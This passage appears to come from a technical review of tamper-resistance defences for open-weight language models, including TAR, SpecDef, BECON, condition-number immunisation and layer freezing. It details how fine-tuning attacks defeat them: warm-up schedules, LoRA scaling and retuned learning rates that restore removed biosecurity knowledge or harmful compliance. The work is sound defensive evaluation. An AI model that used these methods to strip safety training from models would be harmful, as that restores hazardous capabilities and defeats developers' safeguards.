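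If so, a gentler start should help the attacker. One of the original configurations already had a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually from near zero over the first 30 steps. Qi and colleagues extended the warm-up to 100 steps and let the rate decline slowly afterwards. The spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. Every run now recovered most of the model's biosecurity accuracy, still with full fine-tuning and the same peak learning rate.

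This experiment changed both the warm-up and the later decline. The decline can't have removed the spike, because it began after the warm-up ended, but it may have contributed to the final accuracy.

The gentler attack worked even when fine-tuning on the retain set, biology text that TAR was not supposed to affect. In the original tests, 500 steps of full fine-tuning on this set with an abrupt start left accuracy at 24%, but accuracy largely recovered with 1,000 steps and the gentler start. As with RepNoise, this suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

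Tamirisa and colleagues describe the same early phase as a success. In one of their own test attacks, the model's entropy on hazardous text stayed close to the maximum for about 200 steps, which is what L_TR rewards.

That description and the one by Qi and colleagues are compatible. TAR rewards weights that lead to confusion under an abrupt full fine-tuning attack, and very disruptive first few steps can produce that confusion.

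The damage extended beyond biology. Tamirisa and colleagues report that whenever TAR kept accuracy on hazardous knowledge low after an attack, accuracy on the retained subjects was also low, whereas it stayed high for many of the other defences. They argue that this loss is acceptable because the attacker is responsible for preserving the model's abilities. That is fair if the attacker gets only one attempt, but a determined attacker will try other settings.

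Because AdamW rescales its steps, a large gradient does not automatically produce a large change in the weights. More likely, the loss is so steep around the defended weights that even a step of ordinary size does great damage. Warm-up would then help by keeping the steps small until the model has left the steep region. This is an inference, since Qi and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved.

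### Patching the defence

Tamirisa and colleagues reply that future work could easily fix TAR's remaining weaknesses, because TAR can train against any attack its developers know about. They had already done this once, after earlier versions of TAR did badly against attackers who combined training on the retain and forget sets. Two such attackers brought biosecurity accuracy to 58.7% on average. After the developers added this kind of attack to the simulated ones, the figure fell to 29.7%. The simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps, while the test attacks lasted 500.

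The patch also helped against other attackers. The average over all 26 fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the average over the remaining 24 must have fallen by about eight points.

This is good evidence that TAR can be trained to resist a new sequence of data. It is much weaker evidence about LoRA, because the added attacker used full fine-tuning like all the others. LoRA also brought this same patched model to 68%, so the resistance gained from the patch did not carry over to LoRA.

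Patching may also make the model less capable. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave tamper resistance four times as much weight in training, average accuracy after attack fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but accuracy on the retained subjects also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%. Resisting more kinds of attack could reduce capability in a similar way. A developer also has to apply every patch before publishing the weights.

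### Two explanations of the gap

One possible explanation is that TAR's protection was specific to the type of fine-tuning it trained against. Every simulated attacker could update every weight, so TAR corrected the model only at points that full fine-tuning had reached. LoRA's low-rank updates take the model along a different path, where TAR may have made no corrections. Tamirisa and colleagues propose a similar explanation.

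The other possibility, the step-size explanation, is that LoRA succeeded because its small first steps avoided the instability that ruined the full fine-tuning runs. This is an inference from the loss spike and how LoRA works, and neither Tamirisa and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues tested it directly.

A rough calculation shows why it is plausible. On its first step, Adam moves every trained parameter by about the learning rate η. Under full fine-tuning, each entry of a weight matrix therefore changes by about η. Under LoRA, only B moves at first, and its effect on the weights passes through the small random entries of A. With a common default initialisation, those entries have a typical size of 1/√(3n) in a matrix with n columns. TAR's LoRA attackers used rank 16 and α = 32, so α/r was 2. For n = 4,096, the typical change in an entry of the weight matrix is

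2η × √(16 / (3 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.07η.

So LoRA's first step is about 14 times smaller than full fine-tuning's at the same learning rate. Its steps then tend to grow as B moves away from zero, which resembles a built-in warm-up.

The best evidence for the step-size explanation is that full fine-tuning also broke the biosecurity model when its steps were small. It succeeded with the gentler start used by Qi and colleagues, and in the original tests two full fine-tuning attackers with a tenth of the usual learning rate reached 60% and 61% within 500 steps. Breaking TAR therefore does not require a low-rank update. This leaves much less need for another explanation of LoRA's success, though it does not prove that small steps were the reason.

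The chemical and cybersecurity results, however, suggest that small steps are not the only reason LoRA succeeded against TAR. On those subjects, full fine-tuning at a tenth of the usual learning rate left TAR's accuracy between 25% and 30%, while LoRA raised it to between 32% and 38%. The lower rate was still high enough for the model to learn, because the same full fine-tuning attackers broke all four of the other defences on both subjects.

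The results of two attackers that used full fine-tuning are also hard to reconcile with the step-size explanation. Their schedule repeatedly lowers the learning rate and then resets it. It normally starts at the full rate, yet they reached 53% and 52% on biosecurity. Apparently a run can recover from a rough start if the rate falls later, so the first few steps matter but may not fully determine the outcome.

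The patching experiment gives the operator explanation some indirect support, since it shows that TAR's protection depends on which attacks it trained against. But those attacks shared an abrupt start as well as an operator, and TAR could have fitted either one. The step-size explanation seems stronger for biosecurity. For the other subjects the question is open, and both explanations may be partly right.

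### An experiment that would separate them

The original comparison changed the operator and the size of the first steps together. A better experiment would vary them separately, by measuring how far the weight matrices actually move and adjusting the learning rates until the two operators match. The explanations then make opposite predictions about the biosecurity model:

| Attack | Operator explanation | Step-size explanation |
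|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with first steps as small as LoRA's | TAR holds | TAR fails |
| LoRA with first steps as large as full fine-tuning's | TAR fails | TAR holds |

Qi and colleagues have in effect run a rough version of the attack in the first row, and TAR failed. The attack in the second row would be more informative. It would need an undefended model as a control, because LoRA with very large steps might ruin any model. If large-step LoRA trained the undefended model normally but produced a loss spike in the TAR model, that would be strong evidence for the step-size explanation. Each attack would also need several seeds, because TAR's results vary so much between runs, and ideally a sweep like the one Hossain and colleagues automated.

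Retraining TAR would test the operator explanation more directly. A developer could replace the six simulated attackers with LoRA attackers, then attack the new model with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, again matching the step sizes. If the new model resisted LoRA but not full fine-tuning, TAR would be fitting the operator used in training. If it resisted both, the developers' confidence in patching would look justified.

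A check that takes less compute is to plot the loss and gradients at the start of a LoRA attack on the existing model. Qi and colleagues published these curves only for full fine-tuning. If the loss under LoRA also spiked and then recovered, small first steps could not fully explain why the attack succeeded.

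## Defences that make training slow, and which attackers they slow

TAR builds resistance by training against simulated attacks. Other defences use the mathematics of optimisation to reshape the loss so that each training step achieves less, in the hope that the attacker runs out of steps. Whether that works depends on which weights the attacker trains and how they search for good values.

### The linear probe

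The slowdown has an exact formula for a linear probe trained with a squared loss. Training adjusts the probe's weights w to minimise ½‖Φw − y‖², where each row of Φ holds the frozen features of one training example and y holds the targets. The curvature of this loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as w changes, is H = ΦᵀΦ. Up to centring and scaling, H is the covariance of the features.

If w* is the best set of weights, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns the error w − w* into

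(I − ηH)(w − w*).

In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, because the error there grows once η exceeds 2/λ_max. The flattest direction then determines how long the attacker has to wait. The ratio κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. At the best fixed learning rate, 2/(λ_max + λ_min), the error shrinks by a factor of at least

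(κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

per step. Reducing it a hundredfold takes about 2.3κ steps: 23 steps when κ is 10, and 23,000 when κ is 10,000.

That is the worst case for how long the weights take to converge, and the loss can fall much faster. Suppose a probe has two weights with curvatures 1 and 0.0001, so that κ is 10,000, and each weight starts one unit from its best value. With a learning rate of 1, the first step removes all the error in the steep direction and cuts the loss by 99.99%, although the other weight has barely moved. A large condition number therefore slows an attacker only if their task depends on the flat directions.

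### Immunised features

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use this slowdown as a defence. They consider a model immunised if its features make the condition number for the harmful task much larger than it is with the raw inputs, without increasing the condition number for the ordinary task. The model must also still do the ordinary task well.

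For a linear feature extractor θ and input data X, the probe's curvature is θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX. The defender looks for one θ that makes this matrix badly conditioned for the harmful data and well conditioned for the ordinary data. Suppose there are two input features and K is diagonal, with entries (100, 1) for the ordinary data and (1, 1) for the harmful data. Multiplying the first feature by 0.1 changes these entries to (1, 1) and (0.01, 1). The ordinary condition number falls from 100 to 1, while the harmful one rises from 1 to 100. No θ could achieve both aims if the two datasets varied most and least along the same directions, in the same order.

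The experiments used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. On a dataset of house sales with 79 features, the "harmful" task was predicting the sale price and the ordinary task was predicting the lot area. Immunisation multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 19 and divided the ordinary task's by about the same factor. Maximising only the harmful task's condition number multiplied it by 90, but also multiplied the ordinary task's by 72. On images of handwritten digits, the full method worked for all 90 pairs of tasks.

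Zheng and colleagues then trained probes on the house data using exact line search, which picks the step length that lowers the loss most at each iteration. This was a good choice because a badly chosen fixed learning rate could hide or exaggerate the effect of the condition number. Compared with training on the raw inputs, the probe converged more slowly on the harmful task and faster on the ordinary task.

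The theory does not cover deep networks, but the method was also tested on two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Recognising car models and guessing the country where a photo was taken stood in for harmful tasks. For ResNet18, the harmful condition number rose by a factor of only 2.4 for cars and 3.3 for countries, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4% and 65.0% respectively. The method worked better on a vision transformer, where the harmful condition number rose by factors of 8 and 21 and ImageNet accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

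These condition numbers are rough because, to save memory, they were computed from groups of 100 images, while ResNet18 produces 512 features per image. A curvature matrix built from 100 images has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the estimate misses most of the directions. The test accuracies are more persuasive, since probes trained by gradient descent on the immunised features also scored lowest on cars of all the methods compared.

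### A solver that takes no steps

Gradient descent is not the only way to fit a linear probe. With a squared loss, the best weights satisfy

ΦᵀΦ w = Φᵀy,

which a computer can solve directly. For the house data this means solving 79 equations, and the amount of arithmetic is the same whether κ is 10 or 10,000.

The condition number κ still affects rounding error. As a rule of thumb, solving these equations loses log₁₀ κ significant digits. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so a κ of 10,000 leaves about 12, far more than a probe needs. Immunisation would have to raise κ by many more orders of magnitude before rounding error gave any protection.

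The immunised features also contain as much information as before. Zheng and colleagues point out that an invertible θ cannot reduce the best achievable performance on the ordinary task, because the output layer can undo any invertible transformation. The same argument applies to the harmful task. In the linear experiments, the defence therefore changed how long gradient descent takes but not what it converges to.

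This is less certain for deep networks, because a nonlinear feature extractor can discard information. Slow gradient descent alone does not show that it has. To test whether the features are useless to an attacker, an evaluator should also fit the probe with a direct solver on both the defended and the undefended model. Classification losses usually have no closed-form solution, but Newton's method, which corrects each step for curvature, serves much the same purpose. If the probe is equally accurate on both models, the defence has only slowed gradient descent.

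The method may also not work against attackers who train more than an output layer. Nguyen and colleagues adapted it directly to language models and attacked them with LoRA. The harmfulness score was no lower than with ordinary safety training.

### Raising curvature inside a network

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, try to slow down training throughout a deep network. Their defence, SpecDef, relies on the fact that steep curvature anywhere forces small steps. It runs once, before release:

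1. Choose a few weight matrices, usually five in the language models.
2. Multiply the 25 largest singular values of each by a large number, here called m.
3. Insert an extra linear layer after each that divides the same directions by m.

The two changes cancel out, so the model's outputs stay the same. Even with m at one billion, benchmark scores moved by no more than one percentage point.

A network with one weight shows why training becomes harder. Suppose the output is ux, the input x is 1 and the target is 1, so the best weight is u = 1. SpecDef sets u to m and adds a second weight v = 1/m, which makes the output vux. With the loss ½(vux − 1)², the curvature is u² = m² in v and v² = 1/m² in u. When m is 1,000, the curvatures are a million and a millionth. Training v by gradient descent then requires a learning rate below 0.000002, and at that rate u hardly moves.

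Full fine-tuning normally uses the same learning rate for every weight, so the steepest direction limits how fast the whole network can train. Rosati and colleagues want to lower that limit until the updates have no numerical effect.

A direct solver overcomes a linear probe's bad conditioning, but nothing comparable exists for a language model with billions of parameters. Some optimisers are designed to correct for curvature, and Rosati and colleagues used three of them to attack a defended Llama-3.1-8B. Muon worked best, but all its runs diverged once m reached 100,000. They count a run as diverged when it doubles the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. An attack that ruins the model this way counts as a success for the defence.

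They also prove a fundamental limit: a sufficiently informed attacker can undo any defence of this kind at a manageable cost.

### The curvature that a restricted attacker faces

Full fine-tuning meets the whole curvature matrix H. Suppose instead that an attacker can only move the weights in certain directions, the columns of a matrix J. If z holds the numbers they train, the weights are θ₀ + Jz, and the chain rule gives

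- gradient with respect to z: Jᵀg
- curvature with respect to z: JᵀHJ

where g is the gradient for full fine-tuning. With partial fine-tuning, J simply picks out the trainable weights, and JᵀHJ is the block of H that belongs to them. With LoRA, J depends on the matrix A, so the formula is exact for B on the first step, but J changes once A starts to move.

If the columns of J are orthonormal, the eigenvalues of JᵀHJ lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H. When H has no negative eigenvalues, the restricted problem is therefore never worse conditioned than the full one, and it may be much better conditioned. But the restricted attacker may be unable to reach the weights they want.

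If the small network has a third weight s = 1, so that its output is svux, an attacker who trains only s faces a curvature of (vu)² = 1, the same as before the defence, because the defence does not change the product vu. In large networks too, the loss depends on the untreated weights exactly as it did before SpecDef, apart from rounding. How much SpecDef slows a LoRA attack should therefore depend on whether the adapters are on the treated layers.

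Rosati and colleagues tested LoRA attacks on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, using rank-8 adapters on the MLP up and down projections in layers 7, 15 and 24. Without the defence, the attacks took 193 to 580 steps to push the harmfulness score above 0.6, depending on the learning rate. With the defence applied to five layers and m set to 10,000, every run diverged within ten steps.

The defence failed when the multiplier m was 1,000. At the lowest learning rate, the attacks stopped after an average of 16 steps with a mean harmfulness of 0.67. Moderate multipliers can speed up training because they enlarge the gradients without making the steps unstable. However, at least one of these runs diverged, and the classifier sometimes labels broken text as harmful, so the score may overstate the attackers' success.

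Treating a single layer did not stop LoRA on this model, though this may not be specific to LoRA. When Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with full fine-tuning after treating one layer, at least one of three runs survived at every learning rate, with multipliers up to 10,000. With five treated layers and a multiplier of at least 5,000, every run diverged.

The choice of matrix mattered as well. Treating one attention output matrix kept harmfulness at or below 0.06, whether the matrix was in an early, middle or late layer. Treating a single up projection in the middle or late layers left harmfulness at about 0.55. These results also come from full fine-tuning, so where the defender applies the treatment matters even when the attacker trains all the weights.

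The GPT-OSS result is slightly puzzling because SpecDef's usual recipe leaves the up and down projections untreated, and the adapters were attached to those matrices. In exact arithmetic, such adapters should train as they do in the undefended model, yet the runs diverged. Either the adapters and the treated layers overlapped in this test, or the huge singular values amplified rounding errors until training broke down. Training the same adapters at higher numerical precision would help show which explanation is right.

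An image-generation test shows the effect of coverage more clearly. Rosati and colleagues took a version of Stable Diffusion that its developers had trained not to produce nudity, and used LoRA to bring it back. With m at 10,000, they varied the number of treated attention matrices:

| Treated matrices | Images with nudity after the attack, out of 205 |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| 1 | 103 |
| 5 | 83 |
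| 25 | 0 |
| All 48 | 0 |

The learning rate matters too, because as curvature gets steeper, the range of useful rates first shifts down and then disappears. A similar test of SpecDef used LoRA to restore a painting style that had been removed from the model. With all 48 matrices treated and m at 10,000, SpecDef blocked the attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 but not at 0.000001. An older defence, IMMA, failed at the higher rate but held at the lower one, presumably because the adapters hardly learned anything there. An evaluator who reused the undefended model's best learning rate would have concluded that SpecDef had worked.

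These tests show that SpecDef can stop some LoRA attacks when m is large and enough layers are treated. They don't show whether it slows LoRA or full fine-tuning more, because none of them compares the two on the same defended model.

### Plateaus

BECON adds a second idea. Nguyen and colleagues object that a large condition number does not guarantee slow training, for much the same reason that the two-weight probe could lose 99.99% of its loss in one step. They derive a lower bound on the loss that remains after t steps of gradient descent. Measured from the minimum loss, and slightly simplified, it is

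remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ × initial loss − c × (weighted sum of squared gradients along the way),

where c grows with the learning rate. A large κ keeps the first term close to the initial loss. Large gradients can still cancel it through the second term. To guarantee slow training, the defender therefore needs small gradients as well, which means placing the model on a plateau of the harmful loss.

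During training, BECON takes a small trial step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest. The loss falls by roughly ρ times the size of the gradient, and BECON penalises that fall. Two further terms are meant to widen the gap between the largest and smallest curvature, using small-batch gradients as an estimate that takes little compute. An ordinary safety-training term keeps the model refusing, so that the plateau lies around safe behaviour rather than the harmful optimum.

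The curvature terms and the plateau term both seem to contribute. In the fine-tuning-service test where BECON cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 3.7%, the curvature terms alone reduced them to 20.1% and the plateau term alone to 10.4%. When the harmless task was classifying sentiment instead of solving maths problems, the curvature terms alone did far more, cutting harmful answers from 36.3% to 12.5%.

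The theory does not fully cover the defence's likely attackers, for two reasons. First, it assumes plain gradient descent on a convex loss, but the attackers used AdamW, which rescales its steps and so may cross a plateau sooner than the bound suggests. Second, BECON trains through LoRA adapters and estimates curvature over their parameters. In the notation above, it shapes JᵀHJ for its own J. A new LoRA attacker has a different J, and full fine-tuning is not restricted to adapter parameters. Nguyen and colleagues checked that the condition number rose, but only for one adapter in the last block of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

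BECON delayed the damage from LoRA attackers who trained only on harmful data. The share of harmful answers was 3.4% after 10 epochs, 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. The share also rose with the learning rate, from 34.3% at 0.00005 to 47.9% at 0.0001. Booster, an earlier defence that also penalises falls in the harmful loss but has no curvature terms, gave nearly the same results. It did slightly better than BECON at five of the six training lengths and slightly worse at five of the six learning rates.

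Most of these results come from one random seed. Nguyen and colleagues repeated two of the settings with three seeds. BECON's scores varied little, but RepNoise's varied widely, with 10%, 46% and 42% harmful answers at the same learning rate.

### The full fine-tuning tables

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from full fine-tuning attacks with 100 harmful examples that the BECON model remains robust when the attacker updates every parameter.

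| Learning rate | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.9% |
| 0.000002 | 0.7% |
| 0.000005 | 0.9% |
| 0.000007 | 1.1% |
| 0.00001 | 4.9% |

A second sweep varied the number of epochs from one to five, and harmful answers rose steadily from 0.9% to 5.9%.

Neither sweep includes an undefended model, so neither shows that these attacks would have broken one. Harmful answers more than quadrupled between the last two learning rates in one sweep, and the highest figure in the other came from the longest run, so the worst case probably lies outside the tested settings.

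Results from other models suggest that most of these attacks were too weak to be informative. At the paper's usual batch size of 16, five epochs on 100 examples take about 35 steps. When Rosati and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness score took 63 steps to pass 0.6 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 293 steps at 0.000001. The BECON test used a different model, data and classifier, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even an undefended model might have looked fairly safe at the lower rates.

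The small number of examples is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 100 can be enough with suitable settings. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained relative of the model in the BECON test, with full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Its refusal rate fell from at least 99% to between 1% and 13%.

BECON's unlearning test is better designed because it includes a control. Nguyen and colleagues removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B with an existing unlearning method, with and without BECON, and then trained both models on the removed material. After three epochs, the model without BECON answered 51% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the model with BECON answered 26%. With 60 training examples, the figures were 63% and 36%. BECON clearly slowed this attack, but the test used a single learning rate,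 so a better-tuned attacker might have closed the gap.

### Freezing chosen layers

A fine-tuning provider can also freeze some layers to control where the attacker can make changes. Lee and colleagues tested this on six safety-trained models. They first attacked each model with LoRA on 100 harmful examples, which almost eliminated refusals. To find where refusal could be recovered, they ran the original and attacked models side by side and copied the original's internal state into the attacked model at a single layer. Copying at early layers had little effect, but copying beyond a certain depth restored refusal.

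Freezing the layers that this result seems to mark as needing protection did not stop the attack. Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to that depth (18 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) and repeated the attack on the remaining layers. Refusal still fell to between 0% and 3% on all six models. In a matched comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which refusal could be recovered moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28, so the attack had done its damage above the frozen layers.

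Full fine-tuning with the same layers frozen also reduced refusal to between 0% and 1% on Llama-3.1-8B, so the result did not depend on LoRA. Lee and colleagues then froze layers recommended by an earlier defence, SPPFT, in four other models. Refusal ended between 0% and 19%, no better than when they froze the same number of layers elsewhere in the model. SPPFT's original tests used a different kind of attacker, one who fine-tuned on backdoor data or ordinary instructions.

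But refusal rates capture only part of the effect. Lee and colleagues also used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge whether the answers were unsafe. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of each network. The table gives the range over three seeds for the LoRA attacks.

| Model | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Same number of upper layers frozen |
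|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

By this measure, attackers who could train only the upper layers did less harm on every model. The models they trained rarely refused outright, but more of the answers were safe, often because they contained a legal or ethical warning. An evaluator who tested OLMo-2-13B with only its upper layers trainable might report useful protection that would disappear if the attacker trained the lower layers instead.

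A mask is one choice of J, so a result for one mask applies to only one block of the curvature matrix and one set of reachable weights. Another mask can make the attack easier even if it leaves the same number of layers trainable. To support a claim about partial fine-tuning in general, an evaluator would have to test masks in several positions, including some that avoid the layers the defender changed.

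Results also differed between operators when the mask was fixed. With the lower layers of Llama-3.1-8B frozen, 89% to 92% of answers were unsafe after LoRA, compared with 67% to 85% after full fine-tuning of the same upper layers. LoRA again did more damage even though full fine-tuning could change more weights, but the learning rates may explain this as well as the operator does. With nothing frozen, the two methods produced almost the same share of unsafe answers.

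Freezing did help against small amounts of harmful data. On Llama-3.1-8B, it preserved refusal when the attacker had ten harmful examples, but not when they had 25. When 5% of a 100-example training set was harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. At 15%, refusal fell to 8% to 14%. A provider could reasonably freeze these layers to protect customers whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker can upload more.

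## Why the same learning rate is not the same attack

When Tamirisa and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on TAR, they gave both the same learning rate. This doesn't make the comparison fair, because the learning rate only sets how far the trained parameters move at each step, and the two methods train different parameters. The same learning rate can therefore change the model drastically under full fine-tuning and very little under LoRA.

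### The first step

LoRA's first step on TAR was about 14 times smaller than full fine-tuning's, and the same calculation works for other LoRA settings. It relies on Adam, which keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient g and another of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second. At the first step, after Adam's standard correction for a short history, the two averages are simply g and g², so the parameter changes by

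−η × g / √(g²) = −η × sign(g).

Every trained parameter moves by η, whether its gradient is large or small. (AdamW, the usual variant, also shrinks the weights slightly, but too little to matter here.)

Take a weight matrix with an input width n of 4,096, like most of the matrices in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Under LoRA, only B moves at first, and each of its entries goes from zero to either η or −η. The entry in row i and column j of the weight matrix then changes by

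ΔWᵢⱼ = (α/r) × η × (±A₁ⱼ ± A₂ⱼ ± … ± Aᵣⱼ).

The usual initialisation, which Thinking Machines also used, draws each entry of A evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n. Such numbers have a variance of 1/(3n). If the signs are roughly unrelated to the individual entries of A, the sum of r of them has a variance of r/(3n), and the typical change is

η × (α/r) × √(r/(3n)).

The table applies this to the LoRA settings in the TAR tests and to those in the tests of Antibody, a defence discussed below.

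| LoRA settings | α/r | √(r/(3 × 4,096)) | First step, as a share of full fine-tuning's |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 16, α = 32 (TAR tests) | 2 | 0.036 | 0.07 |
| r = 32, α = 4 (Antibody tests) | 0.125 | 0.051 | 0.006 |

With the Antibody settings, LoRA's first step is about 157 times smaller than full fine-tuning's at the same learning rate.

The formula describes only the first step, before A has changed. How soon changes in A matter depends on the learning rate. A typical entry of A has a size of about 0.009, so at a learning rate of 0.00002 it takes about 450 steps in the same direction to change by its own size, which is more steps than many attacks use.

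Weight changes of different sizes can produce nearly the same progress on the task. If α stays at 32, the formula makes the typical change four times smaller at rank 256 than at rank 16. Yet Thinking Machines found that the learning curves for different ranks were almost identical at the start of training. A higher-rank update is smaller in each entry but more closely aligned with the gradient, and the two effects cancel.

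With Adam and a given initialisation, the initial speed of learning therefore depends on α multiplied by the learning rate. By this measure, an attack with α = 4 and a learning rate of 0.00001 starts at the same speed as one with α = 32 and a learning rate of 0.00000125. If a paper reports a LoRA learning rate but not α, readers can't tell how fast the attack starts.

### Best rates in practice

Thinking Machines swept the learning rate separately for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA's best rate was about ten times as high as full fine-tuning's, and it changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. A passage of its post, copied to the annotation site Hypothesis, gives preliminary evidence that the ratio rises to about 15 in runs of under roughly 100 steps, which would include many attacks.

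According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, people often keep their full fine-tuning learning rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA. In a test of a defence, this mistake would weaken the LoRA attacker and make the defence look more robust than it is. This makes the TAR result more striking, because LoRA recovered more knowledge than full fine-tuning even though its learning rate was probably well below the best one for LoRA.

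It is tempting to explain the factor of ten by LoRA's small first step, but the numbers do not support this. Alderete and colleagues, who trained classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts, multiplied their adapters by α/√r instead of α/r. With r = 16 and α = 64, the multiplier was 16. Their model's main matrices have an input width of 1,024, so with the usual initialisation the first LoRA step comes to

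16 × √(16 / (3 × 1,024)) ≈ 1.15

times full fine-tuning's at the same rate. LoRA had no small first step to make up for, and its best rate was still ten times higher: 0.00005, against 0.000005 for full fine-tuning. By contrast, the adapters that Thinking Machines trained at rank 256 have a first step of about 0.02 times full fine-tuning's in a 4,096-wide matrix, and their best rate was also about ten times higher. So the first-step calculation is useful for judging how abruptly an attack begins, but it cannot tell an evaluator which rate to use.

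The factor of ten is not fixed either. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the best LoRA learning rate can stay roughly constant as the adapter's rank grows or fall in inverse proportion to it, depending on the initialisation and the scaling factor.

Getting the ratio between the two learning rates right is also not enough for a fair comparison. Alderete and colleagues began with rates of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, the tenfold ratio that earlier work had recommended. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst of the 15 full fine-tuning runs. A search over six rates for each method showed that both starting rates were four times too high. This error lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for LoRA but only 0.2 for full fine-tuning.

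The better rates removed full fine-tuning's lead and cut the standard deviation between LoRA runs from 2.0 points to 0.65. Someone who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that LoRA was weaker and less reliable. The search covered one small model on a harmless task, so the exact losses may not carry over to attacks. But in this search, leaving the learning rate untuned clearly hurt LoRA much more than full fine-tuning.

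Research on LoRA itself has had a similar problem. *Learning Rate Matters* re-tested nine LoRA variants whose substantial reported improvements over ordinary LoRA were often measured under fixed or narrowly tuned settings. A new defence tested under such settings can also appear better than it is.

The effect of a learning rate also depends on the optimiser. Rosati and colleagues tried several optimisers on a Llama model that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge but had no defence against further training. At a learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW brought the model to 66% on the biosecurity questions in about 26 steps, and Sophia brought it to 63% in about 60 steps, but Muon had reached only 29% after 765 steps. Muon uses the learning rate differently, and it passed 60% when the rate was five times higher.

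### Too low and too high

For a given attacker and budget, success usually rises with the learning rate, levels off and then falls.

On the left of this curve, the attacker runs out of steps. Adam moves each parameter by roughly η per step, so T steps can carry it a distance of about ηT. If the harmful weights lie further away than that, the attack stops before it gets there. In Rosati and colleagues' full fine-tuning attacks on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, the number of steps needed to pass a harmfulness score of 0.6 fell steadily as the rate rose:

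| Learning rate | Average steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 293 |
| 0.000005 | 96 |
| 0.000008 | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 63 |
| 0.00003 | 40 |

In 50 steps, only the highest learning rate would normally have succeeded. In 100 steps, four of the five would have, and in 300, all five would have. A failed attack at 0.000005 could therefore mean either that the model is well protected or that the evaluator stopped after 50 steps.

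On the right of the curve, the steps are so large that training ruins the model. It may then produce nonsense, which scores low on harmfulness, or comply with everything but violate the utility constraint. A low score at a single learning rate could therefore mean that the rate is too low and should be raised, or too high and should be lowered. The evaluator has to check the training loss and the model's general ability to tell which.

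A defence can move this curve sideways without lowering its peak. Suppose an attacker trains one weight with plain gradient descent on the loss ½λ(w − w*)², starting one unit from the best value w*. The attacker takes 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows the effect of a defence that changes the curvature λ from 1 to a much smaller or larger value.

| Curvature λ | Error left after 100 steps at a rate of 0.1 | Rate that removes the error in one step |
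|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 1 (no defence) | 0.00003 | 1 |
| 100 | grows without limit | 0.01 |

Both changes look like excellent defences at a learning rate of 0.1, but neither has any effect on an attacker who retunes the rate. Adam would cancel a uniform rescaling like this one, so a real defence has to do something more complicated. But a real defence can still shift which learning rates work. In the painting-style test, SpecDef stopped LoRA at a rate of 0.0001 but failed at 0.000001.

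Lowering the peak is a much stronger result than shifting it, because it means no learning rate within the attacker's budget produces a model that is both harmful and still useful. A shift may still prevent accidents at ordinary learning rates, but a determined attacker will look for the new best rate.

### Relearning across five rates

Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier methods over a range of learning rates. They took 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models that were supposed to have lost their biosecurity knowledge, trained them on 1,020 questions from the WMDP biosecurity set and tested them on 255 others. All the attacks used full fine-tuning with AdamW. Each run lasted at most 510 steps and ended early if accuracy passed 60% or perplexity on ordinary text doubled.

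The table gives the average number of steps and, in brackets, the final accuracy over three seeds. ELM and RMU are unlearning methods and were not designed mainly to resist further training, whereas TAR and RepNoise were.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.482 | 93 (0.607) | 30 (0.651) | 20 (0.618) | 20 (0.629) | 10 (0.609) |
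| ELM | 0.204 | 120 (0.607) | 33 (0.635) | 30 (0.634) | 23 (0.621) | 20 (0.671) |
| RMU | 0.259 | 510 (0.558) | 40 (0.625) | 33 (0.626) | 30 (0.634) | 23 (0.651) |
| RepNoise | 0.325 | 510 (0.468) | 40 (0.629) | 30 (0.616) | 30 (0.627) | 33 (0.650) |
| TAR | 0.290 | 510 (0.307) | 126 (0.609) | 76 (0.620) | 66 (0.638) | 66 (0.618) |

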